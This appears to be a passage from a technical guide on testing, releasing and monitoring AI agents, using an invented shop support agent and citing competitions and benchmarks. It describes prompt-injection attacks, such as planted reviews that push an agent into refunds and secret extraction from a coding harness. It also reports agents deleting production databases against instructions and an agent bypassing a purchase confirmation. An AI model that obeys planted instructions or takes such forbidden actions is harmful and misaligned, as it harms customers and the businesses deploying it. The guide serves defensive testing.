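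People adapt to fixes too. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that security researcher Elad Meged repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from Anthropic's default setup for a coding agent. Each patch closed the hole he had reported but also showed him where to look next. He got in through prompt injection, but the underlying weaknesses were in how the harness decided what to trust. A team that retests only the attacks it has already fixed would miss new ones.

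### Public competitions

The largest tests of this kind are public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported attack success rates near 100% across models and scenarios in one competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower rates in a later competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

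The drop isn't a measure of progress, because an attack in the later competition usually had to make the agent do the harmful action and also keep its final reply from revealing it. The rate also counts every attempt, including those participants used to try out ideas. Opus 4.5 looks much weaker when the same data is counted by scenario, since participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

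Attacks succeeded most often against agents that use tools, like the shop's support agent. The success rate was 4.8% for these agents, 3.1% for agents that operate a screen, and 2.5% for coding agents.

Attacks found on strong models were the most likely to work on other models. Those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A team that collects its test attacks by breaking a weaker model may therefore overestimate how well an agent built on a stronger one resists attack.

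The competition was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. Participants could see the conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Most models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for a single exchange and warn against using them to measure security in real products.

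Gray Swan, which runs the competition, has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's newest project, a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in the harnesses that companies actually use.

### What developers report

Developers publish attack results in their models' system cards. An attacker has to succeed only once, so the most useful figures show the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, which is the attacker's version of pass@k. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6.

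| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.5, strong attacks from Gray Swan** | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| **Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards** | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| **Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards** | 200 | 57.1% |
| **Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment** | 200 | 0% |
| **Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's prompt injection test** | 15 | 5.5% |
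| **Opus 5, the same test** | 15 | 2.0% |

The success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% at one attempt. If every attempt independently had that chance, at least one of ten would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The reported rates are lower, at 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100, probably because some targets are much harder than others. A tester therefore has to measure the rate at 100 attempts instead of calculating it from the rate at one.

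Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The improvement over Opus 4.8 looks real because Gray Swan's test used the same number of attempts for both models. Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.5 is harder because the tests differ.

Comparing companies is even harder. When VentureBeat compared the three companies' documents in mid-2026, Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent work. OpenAI had published one score for one kind, based on known attacks, and Google had published no results. A team choosing between their models would have to run its own attacks on all three, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards.

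### Why a clean result is no guarantee

If 300 random trials show no failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1%. But the rule assumes that future inputs will resemble the tests, and an attacker chooses the input. Let D(x) be the share of test inputs that contain the planted text x, and f(x) the chance that the agent obeys it. Random trials estimate an average:

average risk = sum of D(x) × f(x) over all texts x

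An attacker looks for the worst case:

risk from an attacker = the largest f(x) the attacker can find

Suppose one attack text in a million always works and the others never do. A test of 300 random texts would miss it 99.97% of the time. The tester would correctly conclude that the average risk is below 1%, but an attacker who found the text would succeed in every conversation where the agent read it.

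The competition shows the same gap. An average attempt on Opus 4.5 had a 0.5% chance of success, but when Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. At the shop, the attacker could try different reviews until one produced a refund, then leave that one up for the next customer.

Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts to extract secrets from an email agent built on Opus 4.6 failed. If these had been random trials, the result would suggest that at most about 0.05% of attacks succeed. Willison accepts that developers have made such attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because the failed attempts don't guarantee that the next attacker will fail.

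A low attack success rate shows that particular attackers failed with a certain number of attempts and a certain amount of knowledge. It can rule out low-effort attacks and show whether a new version of the agent is harder to break than the old one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence does not prove it is secure, and that testers should try as hard as they can to break it.

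The shop can get a firmer result by testing what happens after an attack works. A developer can replace the model with a mock that requests a refund on order 1150 during Dana's conversation, and check that the harness rejects the request because the order isn't hers. If the harness enforces that rule everywhere, no wording in a review can get around it. The rule wouldn't stop a review that persuades the agent to refund Dana's undamaged mug or give her false advice, so the shop still has to look for those attacks.

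## Release decisions and monitoring after launch

Testing can't show that the shop's support agent has no faults, so the shop has to decide which failures it can accept and how it will limit the rest. Huo and colleagues advise companies to write acceptance criteria for correct results, safety and compliance before deployment. A team that writes its criteria after seeing the results will be tempted to choose ones the agent already meets.

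### Setting the bar

The shop can start with Anthropic's standard, a pass rate of nearly 100% on regression tests. A hard task can first test what the agent might learn to do, then become a regression test once the agent passes it reliably.

Requiring a 100% pass rate would block good releases, though. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 13% chance of passing 200 trials in a row. If the shop allows up to six failures, that agent will almost always pass, while one that has slipped to 95% will pass about 12% of the time. Someone should still read the failures, because six failures on the same task probably mean that a change broke something.

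Severe violations need a separate limit. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint, so a better average can't offset any decline in it. If a new version of the shop's support agent raises the share of correct refunds from 92% to 96% but gives a customer someone else's address in one of 300 trials, the shop should hold back the release.

How reliable an agent must be before release also depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest might be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. If staff review every refund such an agent proposes and catch eight of every ten mistakes, two wrong refunds in 100 get through instead of ten.

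The shop might therefore set two bars. The numbers here are invented, and a shop with more expensive goods would probably choose stricter ones.

| Result | Staff approve every refund | The agent refunds on its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Regression trials passed** | At least 194 of 200 | At least 194 of 200 |
| **Correct decisions on recent refund requests** | At least 90% | At least 98% |
| **Personal data given to the wrong person** | None in 300 trials | None in 3,000 trials |
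| **Refunds above $100** | The harness blocks them | The harness blocks them |

### A staged release

Huo and colleagues recommend running complete workflows in a staging environment, a copy of the live system with the same tools and data flows. At the shop, this is the last chance to find a broken connection between the agent and the payment service before customers use the agent.

The agent can then run beside staff without acting. A staff member answers the customer as usual, while the agent receives the same messages and proposes its own reply and action. The harness lets the agent read orders but records its refund requests without carrying them out. Because the customer is responding to the staff member, this setup can't show how a whole conversation with the agent would go. When the agent and the staff member disagree, the staff member may be wrong.

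Some companies keep this kind of restriction permanently. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes bug reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Other teams release an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are nearby.

Next, the shop could send a random 5% of its customers to the agent. If it has 2,000 conversations a week, the agent gets 100 of them. A fault that affects one conversation in ten will probably appear within a day or two, but one that affects one in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first week. The shop would need 30 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A small release limits how many customers a fault can reach, but it isn't a good way to find rare faults.

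Delta Air Lines gradually released an agent that can cancel trips. View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* reports that the agent had reached 5% of the airline's app users by June 2026, and that Delta planned to extend it to everyone the next month. In August, a customer posted that she had asked the agent to cancel her outbound flight and keep her return. It told her that the return was still booked, but the refund record she posted listed both flights. One customer's account can't show how often this happens. Testers could look for this fault by canceling half of a round trip and then checking the booking.

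A company can still require approval for costly actions after it releases the agent to more customers. Huo and colleagues advise companies to decide which actions a person must review beforehand, which can be reviewed afterwards, and which need no review. The shop could let the agent look up orders freely, check a sample of refunds under $20 the next day, and have staff approve refunds from $20 to $100 before they are paid. The approval screen should show the order itself as well as the agent's summary, because the summary may be wrong.

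Finally, the shop needs to be able to switch back to the previous version of the agent if failures rise, which means keeping that version's model, instructions and tools. Switching back won't reverse what the new version has already done, so the shop might also hold each refund for an hour before paying it.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the software company PocketOS's live database and backups in nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent had production-level access to the company's hosting service, Railway. Railway had a delayed-deletion feature, but a request through its programming interface bypassed it. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data and now applies its 48-hour delay to such requests too.

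### What live traffic can show

After launch, customers make requests that nobody thought to test. The shop can still monitor the agent without knowing whether each customer deserved a refund. Huo and colleagues recommend setting automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, and regularly reading a sample of transcripts. Code can also check each "Your refund has been issued" message against the refund log.

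But live conversations usually have no reference answer to grade against. If the agent wrongly refuses Dana's refund and she gives up, the transcript may look like a correct refusal. Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse and skewed towards severe problems, and that users rarely explain what went wrong. Feedback may also miss mistakes in the customer's favour, since someone who gets two refunds has little reason to complain.

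Staff need to grade a random sample of conversations, including ones that raised no alert. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* use a judge model to send low-confidence responses to experts, who also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. In other work, such as insurance, an agent's mistake may be discovered only after it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

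The number of failures also means little without the number of conversations. If the shop finds 12 wrong refunds in 4,000 conversations in May and 20 in 10,000 in June, the rate of known failures has fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%, even though the count has risen. Pan, Hong and Xie show the same problem with self-driving cars in California, where four companies rank differently by the total number of times their cars left autonomous mode than by the number of times per mile.

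An alert about a wrong refund may arrive after the money has gone. Pan, Hong and Xie therefore recommend checking actions before they take effect, using a separate control that the agent can't disable. Depending on the risk, the response can range from extra logging to pausing the agent, asking a person or blocking the action.

### From a complaint to a regression test

Suppose a customer complains that the agent promised a refund that never arrived. Staff find the transcript and the payment log, which shows that the payment service timed out. A developer recreates the case with an invented customer and a payment tool that also times out, then runs it 20 times. The agent falsely announces a refund in six of the runs.

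The developer changes the harness so that the agent can't announce a refund until the payment service confirms it, then runs the test again, and the agent passes all 20 trials. The fix has almost certainly helped, because an agent that still failed 30% of the time would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing them all. Checking a fix for a rarer failure takes more trials, because an unrepaired agent that fails 5% of the time would pass all 20 trials 36% of the time.

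The shop then adds the test to its regression tests, with a few variations such as a payment that goes through after the timeout. It can also add a scripted test of the new rule in the harness.

Finding the cause isn't always this easy. Huo and colleagues note that a wrong decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50, and that even the best models are only modestly accurate at locating the step where a long run went wrong. When there are many complaints, they suggest starting with the most frequent ones and those that do the most harm to the business.

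### What to rerun when the model changes

Switching to a better model can make a product worse. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes some teams that had tuned their instructions and tests so closely to one model that a newer one broke the agent, so they kept the old model running alongside the new one. A shop that changes its agent's refund tool can mostly limit retesting to refunds, but a new model can affect everything the agent does.

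| Part of the testing | What the shop should do with a new model |
|---|---|
| **Scripted harness tests** | Record new model replies and rerun the tests, because the new model may write its tool requests differently |
| **Regression tasks** | Run all of them several times with both models |
| **Hard limits** | Start counting clean trials again from zero |
| **Attacks** | Rerun the saved attacks and search for new ones |
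| **Judge model** | Have people label some of the new agent's transcripts |
| **Staged release** | Start again with the agent running beside staff |

When comparing two models, a team should use the same simulated customer and the same judge for both. According to Anthropic, companies with good tests can upgrade models in days, while those without them face weeks of testing.

### Three failures in live products

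In 2025, an AI assistant from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues cite it as one of several agents that seemed capable in internal assessments but failed in use. Withholding the assistant's permission to delete live data would have prevented the deletion.

A test might have found the problem too. Testers could tell the agent not to change a copy of the database, give it a task that would be easier if it deleted the data, and check that nothing is missing afterwards. But if the agent disobeys only rarely, even hundreds of trials could miss it. An ordinary coding test that only checks whether the finished program works would not detect the problem.

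The same year, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, bypassed its confirmation step and bought something its user hadn't authorized. A useful test would ask the agent only to compare prices and check that no order exists at the end, because a test that graded only the comparison could pass an agent that had also bought something. The firmest limit is a payment step that requires a click only the user can make. Monitoring probably wouldn't have helped, because an unwanted order can look just like a wanted one.

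The best-documented case from 2026 involves Meta, which launched an AI support assistant in March. Attackers used its account recovery system to get password reset links for Instagram accounts they didn't own. The Office of the Maine Attorney General records that the breach began on April 17, that Meta discovered it on May 31, and that it affected 20,225 people. SecurityWeek says the true number may be lower because the rightful owners may have made some of the resets themselves. Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

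News reports described attackers tricking a chatbot, but Meta told regulators in a letter that the tool "functioned as intended" (quoted in Devitt, 2026, *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*). CyberInsider reports that Meta blamed a bug in a separate code path. Under either explanation, a tester would catch the fault by requesting a reset link at an email address that doesn't belong to the account and checking that the system doesn't send one.

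This test has to use the real recovery service. If developers had replaced it with a mock that checked addresses correctly, the agent would have passed despite the bug. Grading the agent's politeness or choice of tool wouldn't have revealed the bug either. Monitoring could have caught it by comparing the address for each reset with the one on the account.

Meta disabled its AI support tool when it found the problem. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* reports that Meta promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool, and that the company had said in March that it was testing its AI systems rigorously. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users said they had lost their accounts the day after a spokesperson said the issue was fixed. These users' reports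 are a good reason to rerun the original attack and several variations before announcing a fix, although they don't prove that Meta's fix had failed.

### What teams do and what official guidance asks for

*Measuring Agents in Production* provides the best evidence on current practice. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025, and focuses on the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or a pilot.

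Of the 31 survey participants who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% used judge models and 42% used fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no curated set of tasks with expected results and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. The other five had built their own sets, mostly from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

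Teams compensated by restricting their agents. Of the 60 participants who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Many interviewed teams also relied on security restrictions such as read-only access. These limits may be sensible for an agent whose work experts review anyway, but they leave a company with little evidence if it later wants to remove the reviewer.

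The survey is limited because many participants came from the researchers' own networks, the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and agents have improved a lot since 2025. The researchers advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Teams also lack a shared way to decide when they have tested enough. According to Huo and colleagues, *Tangent*, a 2026 study of testing practices for agent applications, found that developers judge project by project, for example, which unusual cases to cover and how many failures to tolerate.

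Official guidance in the United States mainly covers how to organize this work. Pan, Hong and Xie describe two documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organizations to assign responsibility, map the setting in which a system will operate, measure its performance through testing and monitoring, and manage the problems they find. A 2026 draft called TEVV-Athlon, named after "test, evaluation, verification and validation", sets out a method for evaluations. An organization states its objectives, builds tests for its own setting, takes the measurements and then questions the evidence.

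Rabanser and colleagues cite a much more specific standard from aviation, a US target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Companies that use the NIST documents still have to support their own claims about an agent. Pan, Hong and Xie argue that this requires measured results for the exact configuration a company deploys.

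## Agents that use an application to look for faults

The shop's tester agent uses the same screens as a customer. It opens a copy of the site in a browser, puts a mug in the basket, enters a voucher and pays with the dummy card. Sometimes it follows a test case written by a person, and sometimes it gets only the name of a feature and an instruction to find faults in it. Current agents do much less well when they have no test case to follow.

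### Why scripted tests break

A scripted interface test finds each button or field with a locator, a piece of code that describes the element's position in the page or one of its properties. Salva and Taguelmimt (2025), in *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, give an example from a university website. The script's first click goes to the fifth item in a menu nested two boxes deep in the page header. If a designer adds a menu item above it, the script clicks the wrong link. The same step written in plain language, "Click on European University", would still be correct.

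*SkillShift-Bench* (2026) cites earlier research showing that recorded web scripts fail mostly because locators change or someone reorganizes the page, and less often because a function has disappeared. In the first two cases, the script raises a false alarm and a developer has to repair it. Some tools choose sturdier locators or search the new page for the element that most resembles the missing one.

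At every step, an agent's model gets a screenshot or the page's code and picks the next action, such as clicking a shop's "Pay now" button. Some harnesses also draw a label on each clickable element so that the model can point to it accurately. Because the agent looks at the current page each time, it can probably still find the button if the shop moves it to the bottom of the page or renames it "Place order".

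### From doing a task to testing

An agent built to complete tasks makes a poor tester because it works around faults instead of reporting them. If a user asks a good shopping agent to buy a kettle and the Pay button does nothing, the agent reloads the page or finds another way to pay.

Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues (2025), in *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?*, describe what has to change. The agent has to perform the steps in the order given, even if it sees a shortcut. It has to compare the screen with an expected result along the way, and one mismatch fails the whole test. A test case for the shop's voucher might look like this:

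| Step | Action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Put two $40 pans in the basket | The total is $80 |
| **2** | Enter the voucher for 10% off | The total is $72 |
| **3** | Pay with the dummy card | The confirmation page shows $72 |
| **4** | Open "My orders" | The new order is there, at $72 |

If the voucher takes off only 1%, the tester should stop at step 2 and report a total of $79.20. An ordinary agent would probably go on to place the order, because nothing prevents it.

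Chevrot and colleagues built two testers. For the simpler one, they rewrote the prompt of an existing web agent, telling it that it was a manual tester and should keep track of the steps and mark each expected result as verified or not. The second, PinATA, has one component that keeps track of the test, another that clicks and types, and a third that compares the screenshot with the expected result. When both used GPT-4o, the simpler tester caught 48% of the test cases that should fail and PinATA caught 88%. PinATA also had a better memory and better ways of locating buttons, so the division of work may not explain the whole gain.

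In *Reliable Execution of Natural Language Test Cases for GUI Applications*, Salva altered one step in each of 16 test cases so that it required something the current screen didn't have. When a simple agent ran these tests, it often clicked something else and reported that the step had succeeded. This happened with all three models in the study. A stricter version used fixed rules to check that the right element was on the screen before each action, and with it none of the 16 altered tests passed in any of 20 runs.

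### Following written test cases

To evaluate their AI testers, Chevrot and colleagues had four professional testers write 62 test cases for three web applications: a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. They then changed some of these to require features the applications don't have, producing 51 cases that should fail. One includes a step to press a Cancel button that doesn't exist.

PinATA gave the right verdict in about 70% of the 113 cases, or about 60% if a "fail" counts as right only when it also comes at the correct step.

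With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PinATA wrongly failed good test cases much more often than it wrongly passed bad ones. The researchers treat a test case that should fail as the positive class, so sensitivity is the share of those cases that the agent failed, and specificity is the share of good cases that it passed. Sensitivity was 94% but specificity was only 47%, which means the agent failed more than half of the cases that should have passed. Specificity was 57% with GPT-4o and 56% with Gemini 2.0 Pro. The paper's abstract gives the 94% as specificity, which would lead a team to expect few false alarms, but the results and the conclusion make clear that it is sensitivity. The high sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that failed every test would score 100%.

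Many of the errors came from trouble using the browser. PinATA got 26 cases wrong with all three models, and in 17 of them it couldn't do or see something a person easily could. For example, it couldn't open a second tab, or type a place name one letter at a time so that the site's suggestions appeared. Its screenshots also left out pop-up windows. When PinATA can't carry out a step, it marks the test as failed, so its own limitations get reported as faults in the software.

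Salva's tester has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs in which the agent times out or can't interpret an instruction. Salva ran 65 test cases 20 times each on six websites that behaved as the tests expected. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that a company can run on its own server, the tester never failed a working site and returned "inconclusive" in 0.6% of runs. On 45 altered tests that it should not have passed, it passed 3.7% of runs, mostly because it missed small differences in wording or capitalization. A test took a little over two minutes on average.

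These results look much better than PinATA's, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Salva wrote the test cases to be unambiguous, made sure that each altered action was possible on at most one screen, and simulated faults by changing the tests rather than the websites. A team with loosely worded test cases would probably see more errors. However, both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones are better at operating browsers.

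Developers also need to know whether an agent would give the same verdict if it repeated a test. Salva and Taguelmimt ran each step of their test cases 20 times with eight open-weight models. Only the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged at least 98% accuracy at all three tasks: checking that the screen was ready, performing the action and judging the result. Some of the variation came from ambiguous wording in the tests. When a test required a word to be "present 4 times", some models took this to mean exactly four and others at least four. The same model could also interpret it differently from one run to the next.

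An agent may give the same wrong verdict each time it runs a test. Salva and Taguelmimt found that Qwen3 14B behaved very predictably, including on tests that it consistently got wrong. Rerunning a failed test helps expose a random slip, such as a missed click, but not a misunderstanding that the agent repeats on every run.

### Finding faults without a test case

A written test case covers only what somebody thought to check, but an agent can also explore an application on its own. In *AI Agents for Web Testing*, an early example, an agent given only a web address visited 120 academics' personal websites and found 29 usability problems, many of which traditional tools had missed. It is unknown how many problems the agent missed, because nobody had a full list.

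In *GUITester*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 real faults in 12 Android apps so that they could count the ones agents missed. They wrote 143 tasks that lead an agent to these faults without mentioning them. They describe two ways agents miss a visible fault.

In a to-do app, the command "Clear Completed" left the completed tasks on the screen. One agent noticed this, guessed that the command might need confirming, and looked for another way to remove the tasks. Gao and colleagues call this goal-oriented masking, because the agent hides the fault by working around it. Another agent concluded that it had probably clicked in the wrong place. They call this mistaking of a software fault for the agent's own error execution-bias attribution. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that often misclicks, but it leaves the fault unreported.

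GUITester uses separate components to detect unexpected behavior and to identify its cause. After each action, a monitor checks only whether something unexpected happened, and if so, it stops the agent before the agent can try another route. A second component then reviews the steps, with each click marked on the screenshot, and determines whether the agent or the app was at fault. In one run on the ESPN app, a pop-up closed because the agent had clicked outside it, and then a "Learn More" button did nothing. GUITester correctly attributed the closed pop-up to the agent's mistake and reported the unresponsive button as a fault in the app.

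It also tries small experiments as it uses an app, such as entering odd characters in a search box. When it searched for "@#$%" in the Fox News app, the app returned unrelated stories about politics. A user doing an ordinary task would be unlikely to find this.

Three measures summarize the results. Recall is the share of known faults that the tester finds, which is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of its reports that are right. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

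F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Recall, one attempt | F1, one attempt | Recall, three attempts | F1, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best ordinary agent** | 16.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 33.4% |
| **GUITester** | 28.1% | 32.2% | 47.9% | 48.9% |

The figures for three attempts are pass@3, so a developer who wanted that result would have to sort through three sets of reports.

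GUITester still raised false alarms. It waited three seconds for an article to open in the Zillow app, tried again, and reported a dead link, although the page was only slow. A longer wait would prevent this mistake, but it would slow every test and could make GUITester miss glitches that last a fraction of a second. In the ESPN app, clicking "UFC" correctly opened the section on mixed martial arts, the sport that the UFC promotes, but GUITester reported a fault because its expected result was wrong.

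Some faults are hard to find because they appear only after a long series of actions. *StatePortal* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 such situations in ten applications, most of them games. An agent that clicked through from the opening screen reached the right situation in 7.8% of trials and completed none of the tests. The researchers then had another agent read each application's code and build a saved state for the test to start from. With these saved states, the clicking agent reached the right situation in 36.6% of trials and completed 10.4%. GPT-6 Astra, which they tested separately, completed no tests without the saved states and 14.2% with them.

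A shop's website is much easier to operate than most games, but saved states would help there too. To test what happens when a customer returns the second item of a partly refunded order, the shop can load a database that already contains the order. The agent then doesn't have to buy two items and return one first.

### Checks that the agent never lists

An agent exploring an application also has to decide what to check. In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents do this separately from how well they carry out the checks. They used an AI service to generate 100 web applications from written instructions. People wrote a checklist for each application and recorded which items failed. The agent received the instructions and the application, and had to write its own checklist and work through it.

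None of the ten models reached an F1 score of 30%. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 26.4%. It found a third of the faults, and about a quarter of its fault reports on the listed items were correct.

The agents' checklists covered only 60% to 66% of the items that people had listed. They covered about 80% of the basic functions but only around half of the constraints, which are rules that the instructions imply without stating. In a system for booking meeting rooms, for example, two people shouldn't be able to reserve the same room at the same time. Similarly, two customers of the shop shouldn't both be able to buy the last kettle, but a tester that tries the checkout with one customer at a time can't check this.

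When Kong and colleagues gave the agents the human checklist, all the models they tried this way did better. GPT-5.1 found 63.4% of the faults, nearly twice as many as without the checklist, but missed the rest even though it had been given the relevant checks. The agents tended to mark an item as passed when they saw no clear sign of a problem, and they sometimes mistook a slow screen update for a fault.

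The models in that study date from 2025 and early 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to how the best current agents perform. The missing checks are a more lasting concern, because an agent that gets better at clicking and reading screens will still miss faults it doesn't look for.

### Two hundred real bugs

In *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested much newer agents on real bugs. They took one bug from each of 200 open-source web applications, choosing bugs that the developers had later fixed. They restored the version with the bug and reproduced the bug by hand. The agent received a single sentence, such as "Find and fix issues in Focalboard's board sharing and membership." It had up to eight hours to work with the source code, a running copy of the application and a browser. To pass, it had to find the bug and repair it without breaking nearby features.

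The best of 15 agents passed 59.0% of the tasks, and nine passed fewer than half. The table shows the five agents with the highest scores, one cheap agent and the agent with the lowest score.

| Model | Tasks passed | Average time | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.6** | 59.0% | 12 minutes | $6.41 |
| **Qwen 3.8 Flash** | 57.5% | 102 minutes | $0.76 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 56.5% | 28 minutes | $11.76 |
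| **Claude Opus 5** | 56.5% | 43 minutes | $25.01 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 56.5% | 14 minutes | $5.73 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 42.0% | 17 minutes | $0.15 |
| **Qwen 3.8 Max** | 28.0% | 25 minutes | $2.51 |

With 200 tasks, a difference of two or three percentage points could easily be chance, so the top five are roughly equal in quality, but their costs differ widely.

The researchers also looked at how far each agent got. A language model compared the transcripts of 14 agents with a description of the real bug to judge the first three stages in the table below. Browser tests determined the results for the last two.

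| Stage reached | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| **Reached the feature with the bug** | 75.4% |
| **Identified the faulty behaviour** | 50.0% |
| **Found the cause** | 43.8% |
| **Repaired it** | 41.0% |
| **Repaired it and kept nearby features working** | 40.8% |

The agents' most common point of failure was identifying the fault after reaching the feature that contained it. A third of the attempts that reached the feature failed at this step. Almost as many attempts never reached the feature. On AbanteCart, an online-shop program, Grok 4.6 fixed problems with phone numbers and addresses on the account page but never tried uploading an ID photo, where the bug was. Four out of five attempts that identified the fault passed the task.

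The Focalboard task shows how an agent can see a fault without recognizing it. In Focalboard, a project management tool, a board that one user shares with another should appear in the second user's sidebar, but it didn't. To see this, a tester has to create a board, share it, log out and log in as the other user. The researchers examined four agents that did all of this and reached the sidebar where the board was missing. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 recognized the fault and repaired it. GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment. Claude Opus 5 decided that the behaviour was intended because the application's existing tests, which shared the fault, didn't expect the sidebar to change.

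Five of the agents also attempted the tasks with a description of the bug. They passed 96.0% to 96.5% of the tasks, compared with 35.0% to 51.5% without a description, and the gap between stronger and weaker agents almost disappeared. But the descriptions were unusually good. For Focalboard, the agents were told that sharing a board should also put it in the member's default sidebar category, which is close to telling them the repair, whereas a customer might write only "I can't find the board you sent me."

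Agents also rarely test in a browser unless someone tells them to. The standard instructions asked them to use the application like a real user. Without this request, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a browser in 2 of 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 in 6. Both models read the code and sent requests directly to the server instead. GLM 5.3's pass rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 42.0% to 39.5%, a drop that may be due to chance.

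Among agents that used a browser, using it more didn't clearly help. Qwen 3.8 Max performed 517 browser actions per task and had the lowest score, while Claude Fable 5.1 used the browser in only a quarter of its turns and tied for third. Extra time also had a limited effect. On a sample of 40 tasks, three agents did better with 40 minutes than with 20, but they didn't improve further with 60 or 80, and the early gains were small enough to be due to chance.

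*SWEeper-Bench* counts only one known bug per application, so an agent that found three other real bugs but missed that one would fail the task. The benchmark also doesn't penalize unnecessary repairs unless they break something, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Because the agents could read the source code, the scores don't show how well they would do using only the screen.

### The same model with exact instructions

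To judge each repair reliably, the researchers built a verifier, an agent that uses the repaired application in a browser without seeing its code. It follows written steps with an exact rule for passing or failing. One set of steps checks whether the bug is gone, and another checks that nearby features still work.

The verifier checked all 200 applications, both with the bug and with the developers' own repair. It wrongly reported the bug as gone in 0.2% of the broken versions and as still present in 0.2% of the repaired ones. In about 0.7% of cases, it also wrongly reported that nearby features had failed their check. Each application cost about 16 cents to check.

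The verifier was GPT-5.6 Luna running in the Codex harness. The same model in the same harness passed only 42.0% of the tasks when it had to find and repair the bugs itself. It could operate the applications well enough, so it mostly lacked knowledge of where to look and what should happen there.

The written steps are very specific. The Focalboard test gives both users' names, their passwords and the title of the board. The agent must look only at the sidebar and may not search for the board or open it by its address, so it can't work around the fault. A failed login counts as a setup problem rather than a failure of the feature, much like Salva's "inconclusive" verdict.

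That result took a lot of human work, because the researchers had reproduced every bug and walked through every test themselves. PinATA did far worse on its written test cases in 2025, but it used older models and less exact instructions, and we can't tell from the two studies how much each of those mattered. For the shop, it is safer to have a tester agent run precise test cases for the things that must work, such as the voucher and the payment. The agent can also explore the shop to look for faults that those cases don't cover.

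### How many reports are true

Suppose the shop gives an exploring tester 100 features to check, each of which either works or doesn't. The tester catches 60% of faults and clears 94% of working features. These rates are invented, but they sound like those of a useful tester.

If 10 features are broken, the tester reports 6 of them. It also wrongly reports 6% of the 90 working features, or 5.4 on average, so slightly more than half of its reports are true. If only one feature is broken, the same detection and false-alarm rates give an average of 0.6 faults caught and 5.9 false alarms, so about one report in eleven is true.

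The general formula uses three quantities:

- *b* is the share of features that are broken.
- *c* is the share of broken features that the tester catches.
- *a* is the share of working features that it wrongly reports.

share of reports that are true = (c × b) / (c × b + a × (1 − b))

The table applies this to the invented tester and to two testers from the studies above, on the assumption that their error rates would be the same in the shop. It uses the higher of the verifier's two false-alarm rates.

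| Tester | Catches | Clears | True and false reports, 10 of 100 broken | True and false reports, 1 of 100 broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented example** | 60% | 94% | 6.0 and 5.4 | 0.6 and 5.9 |
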